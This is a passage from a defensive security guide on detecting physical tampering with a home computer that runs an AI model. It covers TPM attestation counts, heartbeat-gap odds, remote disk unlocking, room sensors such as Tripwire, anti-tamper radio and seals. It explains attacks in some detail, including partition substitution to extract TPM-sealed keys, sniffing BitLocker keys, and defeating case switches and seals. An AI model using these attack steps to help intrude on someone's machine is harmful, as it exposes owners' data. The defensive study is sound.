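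The counts can reveal some attacks that the registers don't show. After the reset attack described earlier, the registers match but the reset count has gone up. Some versions of Thunderspy need the computer to be asleep, and the restart count should go up when it wakes. The counts don't protect against faulTPM, because an intruder with a copy of the TPM's signing key could forge a quote with any numbers in it.

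The owner learns more from the heartbeats and the reset count together than from either alone. The table applies to cases where the owner didn't restart the machine.

| Heartbeats | Reset count | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Unchanged | No interruption, or an intrusion that needs none |
| Stopped for a time | Unchanged | A network fault, or somebody working on the cable or the running machine |
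| Stopped for a time | Higher | A power cut, a crash, an automatic update, or an intruder who switched the machine off |
| Continued | Higher | A reset of the TPM alone, or another computer sending false heartbeats |

The last combination has hardly any innocent explanation, so it should stop the owner from writing. To use the table, the owner has to save the counts before leaving and add one for each restart they order. Server operators often restart machines, so software written for them may not treat a higher count as a failure, and the owner may have to add that check.

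### A service that warns about silence

GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, already has a service of this kind for phones. Its *About* describes how the Auditor app creates a lasting key in the phone's protected hardware and pairs the phone with a verifier, which can be another Android phone or the project's own server. Later reports must be signed with the same key, and Auditor also detects operating system downgrades. As with the home machine's reference values, the owner has to trust the phone's condition at the first pairing.

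GrapheneOS's *Tutorial* explains that, to use the server, the owner creates an account from a separate device, scans a code with the phone and enters an email address. The phone then reports on a schedule, and the server sends an email if no valid report arrives in time. The owner sets both the reporting interval and the delay before an alert. GrapheneOS's *Device integrity monitoring* notes that the pairing expires after 90 days without a valid report.

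Auditor supports Google's Pixel phones from the Pixel 6 onwards but not ordinary PCs, so it can't monitor the home machine. It could check the phone the owner uses as a verifier. It is also an example of how such alerts work in practice.

A GrapheneOS forum user posting as Arnauld (2022) reported that his phone passed a check on 8 May and then stopped sending reports. The server emailed him on 16 May because he had set it to alert him after about a week without a report. He was still receiving alerts on 26 June. Around then he changed the reporting interval to 24 hours, and the phone passed again on 27 June. Nobody in the discussion established why it had sent no reports for 50 days.

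The new pass showed that the phone held the same key and had started with genuine software, which had been updated from the May security release to the June one. It didn't settle what had happened between passes. Arnauld's report also separated facts the hardware had verified from facts the running operating system had supplied, and malware that had taken over the system after start-up could falsify the second group. No alert had arrived that day, so the new interval seemed to him to have solved the problem, but he planned to wait about a week to be sure. Another forum user offered to mark the problem as solved unless he reported otherwise.

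Smaller gaps are routine. Another user, who had asked for hourly reports, found in April 2025 that some arrived two or three hours apart. Android postpones background work to save the battery, so a late report from a phone is weak evidence that anything is wrong. A home machine runs on mains power, so it can keep a stricter schedule, and it needs a much shorter delay before the alert.

### How much a gap should worry the owner

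The earlier odds calculation for a silent machine is a form of Bayes' rule, which can also give the chance of an entry directly:

chance of entry after a gap = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the chance that somebody enters during the trip, as estimated before the gap is known about. The chance of a gap is *d* on a trip with an entry and *f* on a trip without one.

The following numbers are assumed for illustration. An entry produces a gap nine times out of ten, so *d* is 0.9, and innocent gaps occur on 30 per cent of trips, so *f* is 0.3. For an owner with no particular enemies, *p* might be 1 in 10,000. A gap then raises the chance of an entry to about 1 in 3,300, which is three times as high but still little reason to worry. For an owner whose initial chance was 1 per cent, a gap raises it to about 3 per cent.

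The alarm improves when innocent gaps become rarer, but not when the owner worries more. Suppose the owner adds a battery that keeps the machine and router running through power cuts, plus a mobile connection for when the broadband fails, and innocent gaps fall to 1 per cent of trips. If the intruder behaves as before, a gap is now thirty times stronger evidence of an entry. The chance of an entry, given a gap, becomes 0.9 per cent for the first owner and about 48 per cent for the second.

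The reset count provides part of the same benefit without new equipment. Suppose that only one in ten innocent gaps includes a restart, because most are network faults, and that eight in ten entries include a restart. A gap with a restart would then occur on 3 per cent of trips without an entry, and would be much stronger evidence of an entry than a gap alone.

| What the owner observes | Chance on a trip with an entry | Chance on a trip without one | After a prior of 1 in 10,000 | After a prior of 1 in 100 |
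|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap, ordinary home connection | 90% | 30% | About 1 in 3,300 | About 3% |
| A gap with a restart, ordinary home connection | 80% | 3% | About 1 in 380 | About 21% |
| Any gap, with backup power and a second connection | 90% | 1% | About 0.9% | About 48% |

A trip without any gap is also reassuring, though the extra equipment adds little to that reassurance. For the owner who started at 1 in 100, an unbroken run of heartbeats lowers the chance of an entry to about 1 in 700 on the ordinary connection and 1 in 980 with the backups. The reassurance is limited because one entry in ten causes no gap. That share would be far higher for an intruder who knew about the heartbeats and chose a method that left the machine running, and the owner can't estimate that share from past trips.

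Frequent false alarms also make the owner less likely to take them seriously. Someone who makes 20 trips a year would have a gap on about six of them at the 30 per cent rate, but only one gap every five years at 1 per cent. After six harmless gaps in a year, few people would stop writing to the machine because of a seventh.

### How often the power fails

Power cuts probably account for only a small part of the assumed 30 per cent. The average American customer was without power for about five and a half hours in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Germany's network regulator reported an average of about 12 minutes for the same year, counting only interruptions longer than three minutes. American customers typically have one or two recorded interruptions a year. At one and a half a year, a week-long trip has about a 3 per cent chance of including one.

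These averages hide large differences, since a single hurricane can leave one region without power for days while most of the country is unaffected. They also leave out very short interruptions, but a one-second cut is long enough to restart a computer that has no battery, and that restart raises the reset count just as one caused by an intruder would.

Even a modest battery would keep the machine running through nearly all of these short power cuts. If the machine and router together draw 100 watts while idle, a battery that delivers 500 watt-hours would run them for five hours. The owner can also check whether the electricity company reported a fault in the street at the time. A reported fault is a good explanation for the restart, although a patient intruder could wait for a power cut and use it as cover. If the company reported no fault, the cause may have been a fault in the house or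 an intruder switching off the power at the fuse box.

Broadband faults, crashed programs and router updates vary so much between homes that a national average would be of little use. It's better for an owner to run the heartbeats for three months while living at home as usual and count the gaps. If there are none in 90 days, gaps probably occur on fewer than about one day in 30. With a dozen gaps, the owner knows what to fix before relying on the alarm.

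### Unlocking the disk automatically

The most convenient source of the disk key after a restart is the machine's own TPM. The TPM can seal the key, which means it stores the key and releases it only if the registers hold specified values. This lets genuine start-up software unlock the disk without a person. After an overnight power cut, the machine would be answering messages again within a few minutes.

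The intruder can also restart the unaltered machine and wait for it to unlock its own disk. If they can then get past the login screen or into memory, they can obtain the key and the owner's files. On computers with a separate TPM chip, the key may also cross exposed wires on the board. In 2024 a researcher known as stacksmashing used a device costing less than $10 to read a BitLocker key from those wires on an older Lenovo laptop in under a minute. Encrypting communication with the TPM or using a TPM inside the processor prevents this, though faulTPM can extract sealed keys from the affected AMD processors.

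In January 2025 a security researcher who writes as oddlama described a flaw in the way many Linux systems use sealing. The registers record the boot loader, the kernel and the initrd, but often nothing that identifies the encrypted partition they open. An intruder who removes the disk can therefore replace the owner's partition with their own and give it the same identifier. The genuine start-up software runs and is measured correctly. It can't open the substitute with the owner's key, so it falls back on another method, such as a passphrase that the intruder set, and then starts the intruder's system. The registers still have their expected values, so that system can get the key to the owner's real disk from the TPM.

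With the key, the intruder can copy the disk, add a rootkit to the encrypted part and put everything back. The next start uses the original boot loader, kernel and initrd, so the start-up measurements match. If the rootkit loads later as an ordinary program, a verifier that checks only those measurements will pass the machine. An absent owner could still detect two signs of the attack. The heartbeats stop, probably for longer than after a power cut, and the reset count rises by at least two because the machine starts once from the substitute disk and once from the real one.

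A good defence is for the start-up software to measure something unique to the partition it has opened, and stop if the result doesn't match the expected value. systemd, the program that manages most Linux systems, can record such a measurement in register 15, but the owner has to configure both the recording and the check. The owner can instead make the TPM require a PIN as well, which defeats the attack, but then somebody has to enter the PIN after every restart.

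### Fetching the key from a server

A server outside the house can hold part of what the machine needs to unlock its disk. Unlike the TPM, the server is beyond the intruder's reach, and it can withhold that part if the machine has been out of contact for too long.

Mandos, a free program for Linux, works this way. Its server checks that the machine is running, by default every two minutes. After a restart, the initrd contacts the server, identifies itself with a key and receives the disk password in encrypted form. If five minutes pass without a successful check, the server won't release the password until an administrator re-enables the machine. The last check may have come up to two minutes before the power failed, so the machine has between three and five minutes to come back.

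Like DARPA, Mandos depends on an attack taking longer than the time limit. The initrd isn't encrypted, so an intruder who removes the disk can copy the machine's key from it and request the password from another computer. Removing the disk could use up the five minutes, but booting from a prepared USB stick might not, and a practised intruder could have an altered initrd running in time. They could also use a laptop to answer the server's checks while they worked, since these are ordinary pings by default. The owner can make these attacks harder by having the server check the machine's SSH key, and by sealing the Mandos key in the TPM so that an altered initrd can't use it.

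Tang, which works with a program called Clevis on the machine, stores no password on the server. In a toy version with ordinary multiplication, everyone knows the number 2. The server's secret is 7, and it publishes 7 × 2 = 14.

1. When the owner sets up the disk, the machine picks a random 5 and uses 5 × 14 = 70 as the disk key. It saves 5 × 2 = 10, then erases the 5 and the 70.
2. After a restart, it picks a new random 3, adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the saved 10, and sends the server 16.
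3. The server multiplies 16 by its secret and returns 112.
4. The machine subtracts 3 × 14 = 42 and gets 70, the disk key.

The server receives only 16, which the random 3 disguises, so it never obtains the disk key. Anyone could find the secrets by division if Tang used ordinary numbers, so it uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent.

Tang's server keeps no record of its clients and answers anyone who can reach it. This suits an office, where a stolen computer can no longer reach the server, but not an empty house, where an intruder can use the machine on the home network. Tang also has no built-in time limit, so an owner who wants one has to run the server elsewhere and arrange for it to shut down when the heartbeats stop. Clevis can require both Tang and the TPM, so that the disk stays locked if the server is off or the start-up software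 has changed.

A time limit works best when the machine also has a battery, which makes restarts that the owner didn't order unusual enough that a strict limit causes little trouble. Without a battery, the limit has to be long enough to allow for power cuts and short enough to stop an intruder, and there may be no limit that does both.

### Waiting for the owner

The third option is for the owner to unlock the disk manually. The machine starts a small system in the initrd and waits for the owner to connect over SSH, an encrypted protocol for remote logins, and enter the passphrase. Before entering it, the owner has to be sure that they are connected to the right machine and that it is running the right software.

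*How to boot an encrypted system safely* solves this by sealing the machine's SSH key rather than its disk key. If the start-up software is genuine, the TPM releases the SSH key and the owner's computer recognises it. If somebody has altered the software, the machine uses a different, worthless key, and the owner's computer warns that the key has changed. Without this second key, the altered machine would not answer, and the owner might assume the network was down.

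This arrangement also limits the damage if an intruder defeats the TPM, because they obtain a key that identifies the machine but can't read the disk until the owner types the passphrase. The notes therefore advise an owner to consider how long the machine was down, and not to enter the passphrase if the outage looks suspicious. According to the notes, the method is meant for an attacker with some money and won't stop an intelligence agency.

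The substituted partition threatens this method too. An intruder could let the genuine initrd open their own partition, use the system there to get the SSH key from the TPM, and later impersonate the machine with that key. The owner would see the right key and type the passphrase into the intruder's system. The initrd can prevent this by extending one of the TPM's registers before it starts anything from the disk. The TPM then won't release the SSH key until the next restart.

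| Source of the disk key | After a one-minute power cut | After a one-hour power cut | If an intruder restarts the unaltered machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in the TPM | Back within minutes | Back within minutes | The disk unlocks |
| Mandos with its default limit | Back within minutes, if it starts quickly | Locked until the owner enables it | The disk unlocks if the intruder is quick |
| Tang without an added limit | Back within minutes | Back within minutes | The disk unlocks |
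| Passphrase from the owner | Locked until the owner responds | Locked until the owner responds | The disk stays locked |

Waiting for the owner to respond after a restart causes relatively little downtime. If the machine restarts unexpectedly four times a year and the owner takes five hours on average to respond, it is unavailable for 20 hours, or about 0.2 per cent of the year. With automatic unlocking, the same four restarts would cause perhaps a quarter of an hour of downtime. But the longer outages fall at bad times, such as during a long flight, when a scheduled agent that handles the owner's mail would stop working until the owner landed.

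Sealing the disk key in the TPM with a check on the partition is a reasonable choice for an owner who mainly worries about a burglar stealing the computer, since it keeps the machine available and most burglars won't attack a TPM. An owner who fears a deliberate search should keep the passphrase to themselves and decide before leaving which restarts they will accept. One workable rule is to unlock the machine remotely only if the reset count rose by exactly one and the electricity company confirms a power cut at that time. After any other restart, the disk stays locked until the owner has opened the case.

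## Sensors, seals and a second device in the room

Someone who enters the room could load a rootkit on an unlocked machine, fit an interposer beside a memory module or mount a camera above the desk. These attacks leave very different traces, but a sensor that detects the person could warn the owner of all three, whatever the machine reports about itself. Sensors don't help against an attacker who breaks in over the internet, and an intruder in the room can tamper with a sensor as well as with the machine.

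### Tripwire

An intruder may be able to defeat an ordinary home camera by jamming the network, entering, altering the recording and restoring the connection, so that the owner sees only a short outage. fr33-sh's *Tripwire*, a free system from 2025, addresses this with a Raspberry Pi 5 (a small, inexpensive computer), a camera and an infrared motion sensor. The sensor costs a few dollars and responds to the heat of a moving body.

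The owner closes the door and arms the system from a phone. The Pi then sends the phone two random secrets, one for each sensor, such as 58 and 31 (real ones would be far too long to guess). The Pi takes a photograph every second and keeps sending the secrets, and the phone compares them with its saved copies. If the infrared sensor detects someone at 11:00, the Pi immediately erases the 31 and sends an alert. An intruder who then takes control of the Pi can make it send other numbers, but can no longer find out that 31 is the number saved on the phone.

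This is most useful after a network failure. If the connection drops at 10:58 and returns at 11:25, an alert at 11:00 may not get through, but the phone can still check the secrets before the owner writes at 13:00. If both match, neither sensor detected anything during the gap. With only a missed heartbeat, the owner would have to estimate the odds of tampering, but Tripwire can often determine whether a sensor was triggered after reconnection.

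The Pi also has a private key for signing photographs, which it keeps for a few seconds after an alarm so that the owner can see a genuine picture of the cause. In fr33-sh's example, an intruder needs half a second to open the door and three seconds to reach the Pi, so the Pi could safely erase the key after two seconds. If the pictures show a harmless cause, the owner can re-arm the system remotely with new secrets and a new key.

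### Lost connections, power cuts and false triggers

If the network stays down, the phone has no secrets to compare. The owner has to go home, take out the Pi's memory card and check on another computer whether the signatures continue up to their return. This is too late to protect the day's messages, but the home machine probably uses the same connection and can't receive them either. If the home machine responds but the Pi doesn't, the owner should be suspicious and not send it messages, since an intruder could restore one connection and block the other.

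A battery keeps the Pi running through a power cut. Without one, the monitoring stops, and it may not resume when the power returns, because fr33-sh's instructions have the owner start the programs by hand. The camera also needs light, so fr33-sh recommends a lamp that stays on during a power cut. If the lamp went out, the sudden darkness would probably set off the camera's alarm.

fr33-sh acknowledges that an intruder might cut the network, cause a false alarm from outside the room, and enter after the Pi has erased its signing key. Photographs of the intruder would then be unsigned, so the intruder could replace them with pictures of an empty room. If the Pi were the only device with a battery, switching off the electricity at the fuse box might stop the router and trigger the camera at the same time. The owner would still learn that a secret had gone, but the only signed pictures would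 show a dark, empty room, and the owner might wrongly dismiss this as a false alarm.

Harmless triggers create the same opening. DoctorFreeman's *Show HN* post presented Tripwire on Hacker News in December 2025, and a commenter, Thorrez, imagined an insect setting it off an hour before an intruder arrived. The owner would see the insect, stop worrying, and have no reliable record of the later visit. Thorrez suggested that the Pi should replace its secret with a hash of that secret at each alarm. The phone could calculate the same sequence to count the alarms, and an intruder who took over the Pi could advance the sequence but not reverse it.

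DoctorFreeman welcomed the idea. Thorrez then pointed out three problems: owners might ignore a quieter alarm, one insect could appear in many photographs and change the secret each time, and someone who hacked the phone could use its copy of the secret to forge footage.

Tripwire does not protect against an intruder whom both sensors miss. That person can copy the intact secrets and the signing key from the Pi, and every later check will pass. fr33-sh therefore specifies a well-lit room with one entrance and no windows, pets, moving objects or sources of heat. A home AI machine gives off heat and has moving fans, so it should go behind both sensors, where fr33-sh already suggests putting the protected device. In many homes the only suitable room is a large cupboard, where the machine would be harder to cool.

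The camera's settings need care too. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, which is 1 if they are identical, and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. fr33-sh tells owners to measure the lowest score in an undisturbed room, preferably above 0.8, and set the threshold "0.5 to 1" below it. With a lowest score of 0.8, the threshold would be between 0.3 and −0.2, and the camera might miss a person. The intended range is probably 0.05 to 0.1. An owner who tests the camera by walking into the room a few times, as fr33-sh strongly recommends, should discover the problem.

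fr33-sh also says it is unclear how to delete the secrets securely from the disk and memory, and an intruder who recovered them could restore the all-clear. fr33-sh gives no measured detection or false-alarm rates. Tripwire's method is sound in principle, but an owner would have to test how well it works in a particular room.

### Haven and DoNotDisturb

Haven, an earlier Android app, turned a spare phone into a room monitor that logged changes detected by its cameras, microphone, light sensor and motion detector. *Make Your Electronics Tamper-Evident*, a guide for people who fear covert police searches, reported in April 2024 that Haven was no longer maintained, that its remote notifications no longer worked and that it was unreliable on many phones. fr33-sh also calls Haven broken. *I designed and built Tripwire*, an announcement on the Qubes OS forum, offers Tripwire as its successor.

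Without remote notifications, the owner can check Haven's log only after coming home, and by then an intruder may have altered it. *Make Your Electronics Tamper-Evident* recommends adding a video system that sends alerts, preferably one that doesn't depend on a company's cloud service, so that police can't easily learn when the owner comes and goes.

DoNotDisturb is still available, but it monitors a laptop's lid. According to Objective-See's *DoNotDisturb*, version 2.0.0 runs on Apple laptops and can send an alert through the messaging app Telegram when somebody opens the lid, with a photograph from the laptop's camera. The owner has to close the laptop before leaving. That normally puts it to sleep, so it can't answer messages. Desktop computers have no lid to monitor. Objective-See also warns that the program doesn't detect every physical attack. It could protect a second laptop left in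 the house, but it isn't much use for the home machine itself.

### Switches and enclosures that erase keys

A sensor inside the case can detect an intruder who has got past the sensor covering the door. The simplest is a switch that changes position when somebody removes the lid. Many servers have one, and some desktop motherboards have a connector for one. In *Booby Trapping Boxes*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, Ladar Levison and a co-presenter bypassed a Dell server's factory switch on stage. After some fumbling, the co-presenter held the switch down with a thin shim while lifting the lid. The attack worked because every server of that model has its switch in the same place.

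Levison, who ran the encrypted email service Lavabit, recommended adding switches in places that only the owner knows. He and his colleague connected theirs to a small controller inside the server. Some switches closed a circuit when the lid moved and others opened one, so an intruder couldn't know whether to cut a wire or join it. They covered vulnerable connectors with epoxy resin, made the solder joints deliberately weak, and monitored the fans, because removing the fan tray would change the readings. They then gave friends beer in exchange for trying to break in.

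They also had to deal with false alarms. Their tilt sensors went off when somebody removed a neighbouring server from the rack, and once the data centre staff rearranged the cables without telling them. They therefore let the sensitive sensors send warnings and the more reliable contact switches shut the server down. The owner of a home machine could follow the same rule, since a cat or a washing machine may shake the computer without opening its case.

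On an encrypted machine, shutting down is a better response than a warning alone. It locks the disk and starts to clear the memory before the intruder can connect anything, even if the owner's phone is out of range. But one faulty switch can leave the owner without the model for the rest of the trip. A switch also can't detect an attack through an outside port, and it needs its own power to detect somebody opening the case after unplugging the computer.

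Specialised security hardware goes further by erasing its keys. The US government standard FIPS 140 has four levels, and devices at the third and fourth must detect physical attacks and destroy their secrets. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) compares two examples. Amazon's key-management device, at level three, has a hard metal case and a switch under its cover, and it keeps keys only in memory that loses its contents without power. IBM's 4767, at level four, is an expansion card inside a mesh of fine conductors, with sensors for voltage and temperature. Cutting or drilling through the mesh breaks or alters a circuit, which causes the card to erase its keys.

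Staat and colleagues knew of no public real-world attack that had defeated the latest form of such a device, although researchers had used needles to get past the protection in two card-payment terminals. A level-four card could keep the home machine's long-term connection key from an intruder, but it couldn't protect the conversation, because the model runs outside the card. Wrapping a whole gaming computer in a delicate mesh instead would be expensive and would make every repair difficult.

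### Radio inside the case

Staat and colleagues instead fill the case with radio waves. One antenna transmits a signal, which bounces off the metal walls and components and reaches a second antenna by many paths. A foreign object therefore changes the signal's strength at some frequencies. The system records these strengths while the computer is known to be untouched and compares later measurements with them.

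For each frequency, the comparison is:

difference = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ (*a*² + *b*²)

Here *a* is the current strength and *b* is the recorded strength. If nothing has changed, the difference is 0. If the strength falls from 10 to 5, the difference is 1 − 100 ÷ 125, or 0.2. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 also gives 0.2, so faint frequencies count as much as strong ones. The system averages the differences across all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

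Staat and colleagues tested this for ten days in a running Dell server while its processor alternated between idle and full load. A robot repeatedly pushed a needle one millimetre thick four centimetres into the case at 117 positions. Beforehand, the system took 300 measurements of the untouched server and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. It detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with two mass-produced radio chips costing less than $5 each.

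There were no false alarms at these settings because the researchers chose the threshold to exclude them all from the ten days of data, so the result doesn't predict how many an owner would get in the next ten days. The 117 positions were also the favourable ones among the 170 the needle could reach. A large part of the case was in a radio shadow, and covering it would have needed more antennas.

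A home intruder would probably be much easier to detect than a needle, because fitting an interposer would mean opening the lid, which changed the signal more. But the intruder would switch the machine off first, so the radio needs its own battery, and Staat and colleagues say it must treat any loss of power as tampering. The method also assumes a metal case that reflects radio waves well, but many gaming computers have a glass side.

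Fans are a further problem. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method could detect a needle 0.3 millimetres thick in a desktop computer. They wanted to use a much narrower range of frequencies, because the original range could interfere with licensed radio services, but a single fan then spoiled the measurements. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors, which the system can switch to change the paths of the radio waves, and tuned it to reduce the fan's effect.

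| Reflectors | Threshold set with the fan | False alarms with the fan on | Needle insertions missed with the fan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | Off | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings | On | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned settings | Off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned settings | On | 0% | 23% |

These rates apply to each measurement, so at 2.4 per cent a system that measured once a minute would raise about 35 false alarms a day, making it useless to an absent owner. The tuned panel with a threshold set while the fan is running looks more practical, but the graphics card in a home AI machine has several fans that speed up whenever the model generates a response. Nobody has shown that the tuning would hold for days under those conditions.

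Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also question the original design's assumption that an attacker can't predict how tampering will change the signal. An intruder could buy the same computer, measure the effect and transmit a signal that cancels it. Switching the reflectors at random makes this harder because the intruder doesn't know their current settings. The simulated attack still succeeded for some needle positions, though at the best frequencies it hid fewer than 10 per cent of insertions. Both studies kept the measuring equipment outside the case, so turning either design into a working alarm would take a good deal of engineering.

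### Seals

A seal records that somebody has opened something but doesn't raise an alarm. It needn't be strong, only difficult to repair or replace unnoticed. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005) therefore counts a seal as defeated only if the attacker can open and reseal it without detection, so cutting it isn't enough.

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested seals for government agencies and companies. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 seals and defeated all of them with quick, cheap and simple methods. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, extended the work to another 198. The team's later figures for 244 seals give the fastest attack on each by one practised person working alone:

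| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating another of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better, with each extra dollar in price adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack time. Sixty per cent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, which more often involved changing how people fitted and inspected the seal than changing the seal itself. An owner may therefore gain more from taking good photographs and comparing them carefully than from buying a better seal.

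The usual home-made seal is glitter nail polish painted over the case screws. The glitter settles in a random pattern, which the owner photographs. On returning, the owner takes another picture from the same angle and switches rapidly between the two, so that any piece that has moved appears to jump. According to *Make Your Electronics Tamper-Evident*, a contestant defeated such a seal at a competition in 2018, though the polish had large pieces of glitter in only two colours. Independent testers also found that they could lift polish applied over a sticker, reach the screw, and repair the damage with clear polish. Polish applied directly to the screw, with many small pieces in several colours, is harder to defeat.

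Another method is to bury a device in a transparent box of mixed lentils, beans or coloured rice and photograph the pattern from every side. Nobody can take the device out and put thousands of grains back in the same places. A running AI machine would overheat in the box, but the method works for things the owner leaves switched off, such as a backup disk, a spare keyboard or the USB stick used to check the machine.

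Seals can't send an alert to an owner in another city, but a trusted neighbour with a key could photograph them. The owner could then compare the photos with earlier ones on a phone before sending anything private. To make sure the photos are new, the owner could send the neighbour a random number to write on paper and include in the picture, much as a verifier sends a nonce. This check can reveal tampering on the outside of the case, but not a rootkit that an intruder installed through a port.

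Ordinary seals also have to preserve evidence of tampering until somebody looks, which gives an intruder time to remove it. Johnston and Warner's *Anti-Evidence Seals* presents four devices that instead start with secret information indicating that nobody has opened them, and erase it when somebody does. The intruder would then have to recreate information they have never seen. Tripwire applies the same principle to a room and adds a network connection, so the owner can check the result while away.

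### A token that checks the machine on the spot

A design from Karlsruhe combines attestation with a guarded room for a server that processes confidential data, such as medical records. The server sits behind a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. The diode stops the server from leaking the data, but it also stops a distant verifier from sending a nonce and receiving a quote. The solution is to send a small computer, the USB Armory Mk II, to check the server locally.

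1. The verifier loads the token with a checking program, records its keys, and has it carried to the server.
2. The verifier sends a nonce into the room, and the token uses it to request a quote from the server's TPM.
3. The token checks the quote. If it passes, the token gives the server one part of the key to the confidential data.
4. The token displays an encrypted, signed record of the check, and the room's camera carries the picture to the verifier.
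5. The verifier examines the record and, if satisfied, releases the other part of the key.

If the data key were 70, for example, the token might hold 23 and the verifier 47. The server can't read the data until both approve. The verifier also checks the TPM's signature and the nonce in the record, so an attacker who takes over the token still can't forge a passing quote from the server.

The token is most useful for confirming that the right machine is answering. It is plugged into the server in view of a camera and can carry a hard-to-copy pattern that lets the verifier recognise it. In a closed and monitored room, this leaves little opportunity for a relay attack. The room is also supposed to keep out anyone who might fit an interposer, rewrite the firmware or attack the TPM's wiring, since a quote might not reveal such tampering. The token doesn't solve the problem of changes after start-up,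 because it reads the same registers as any other verifier.

In exchange, the verifier has to trust that the room will detect intruders and destroy its keys when one enters, that an independent reviewer certified the room as sound to begin with, and that the camera shows the real room. The token must also be kept away from attackers. The designer found two weaknesses that would let somebody with unsupervised access take control of the token, partly because its memory is encrypted but not protected against alteration.

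An earlier version tried to prevent this by having the token erase its secrets if it detected tampering. That version was too unstable to use because a loose power cable could cause a voltage fluctuation that wiped the keys.

At home, the owner can act as the reviewer, and there is no data diode, so the phone can request a quote directly. If the sensors show that nobody has entered, a token would add little to a quote from the chip whose key the owner recorded. If somebody has entered, they have had unsupervised access to the token too. The split key is more useful and doesn't need a token. The machine could hold one part of its disk key and the phone the other. After a restart, the owner would release the phone's part only if the quote passed and Tripwire's secrets were intact.
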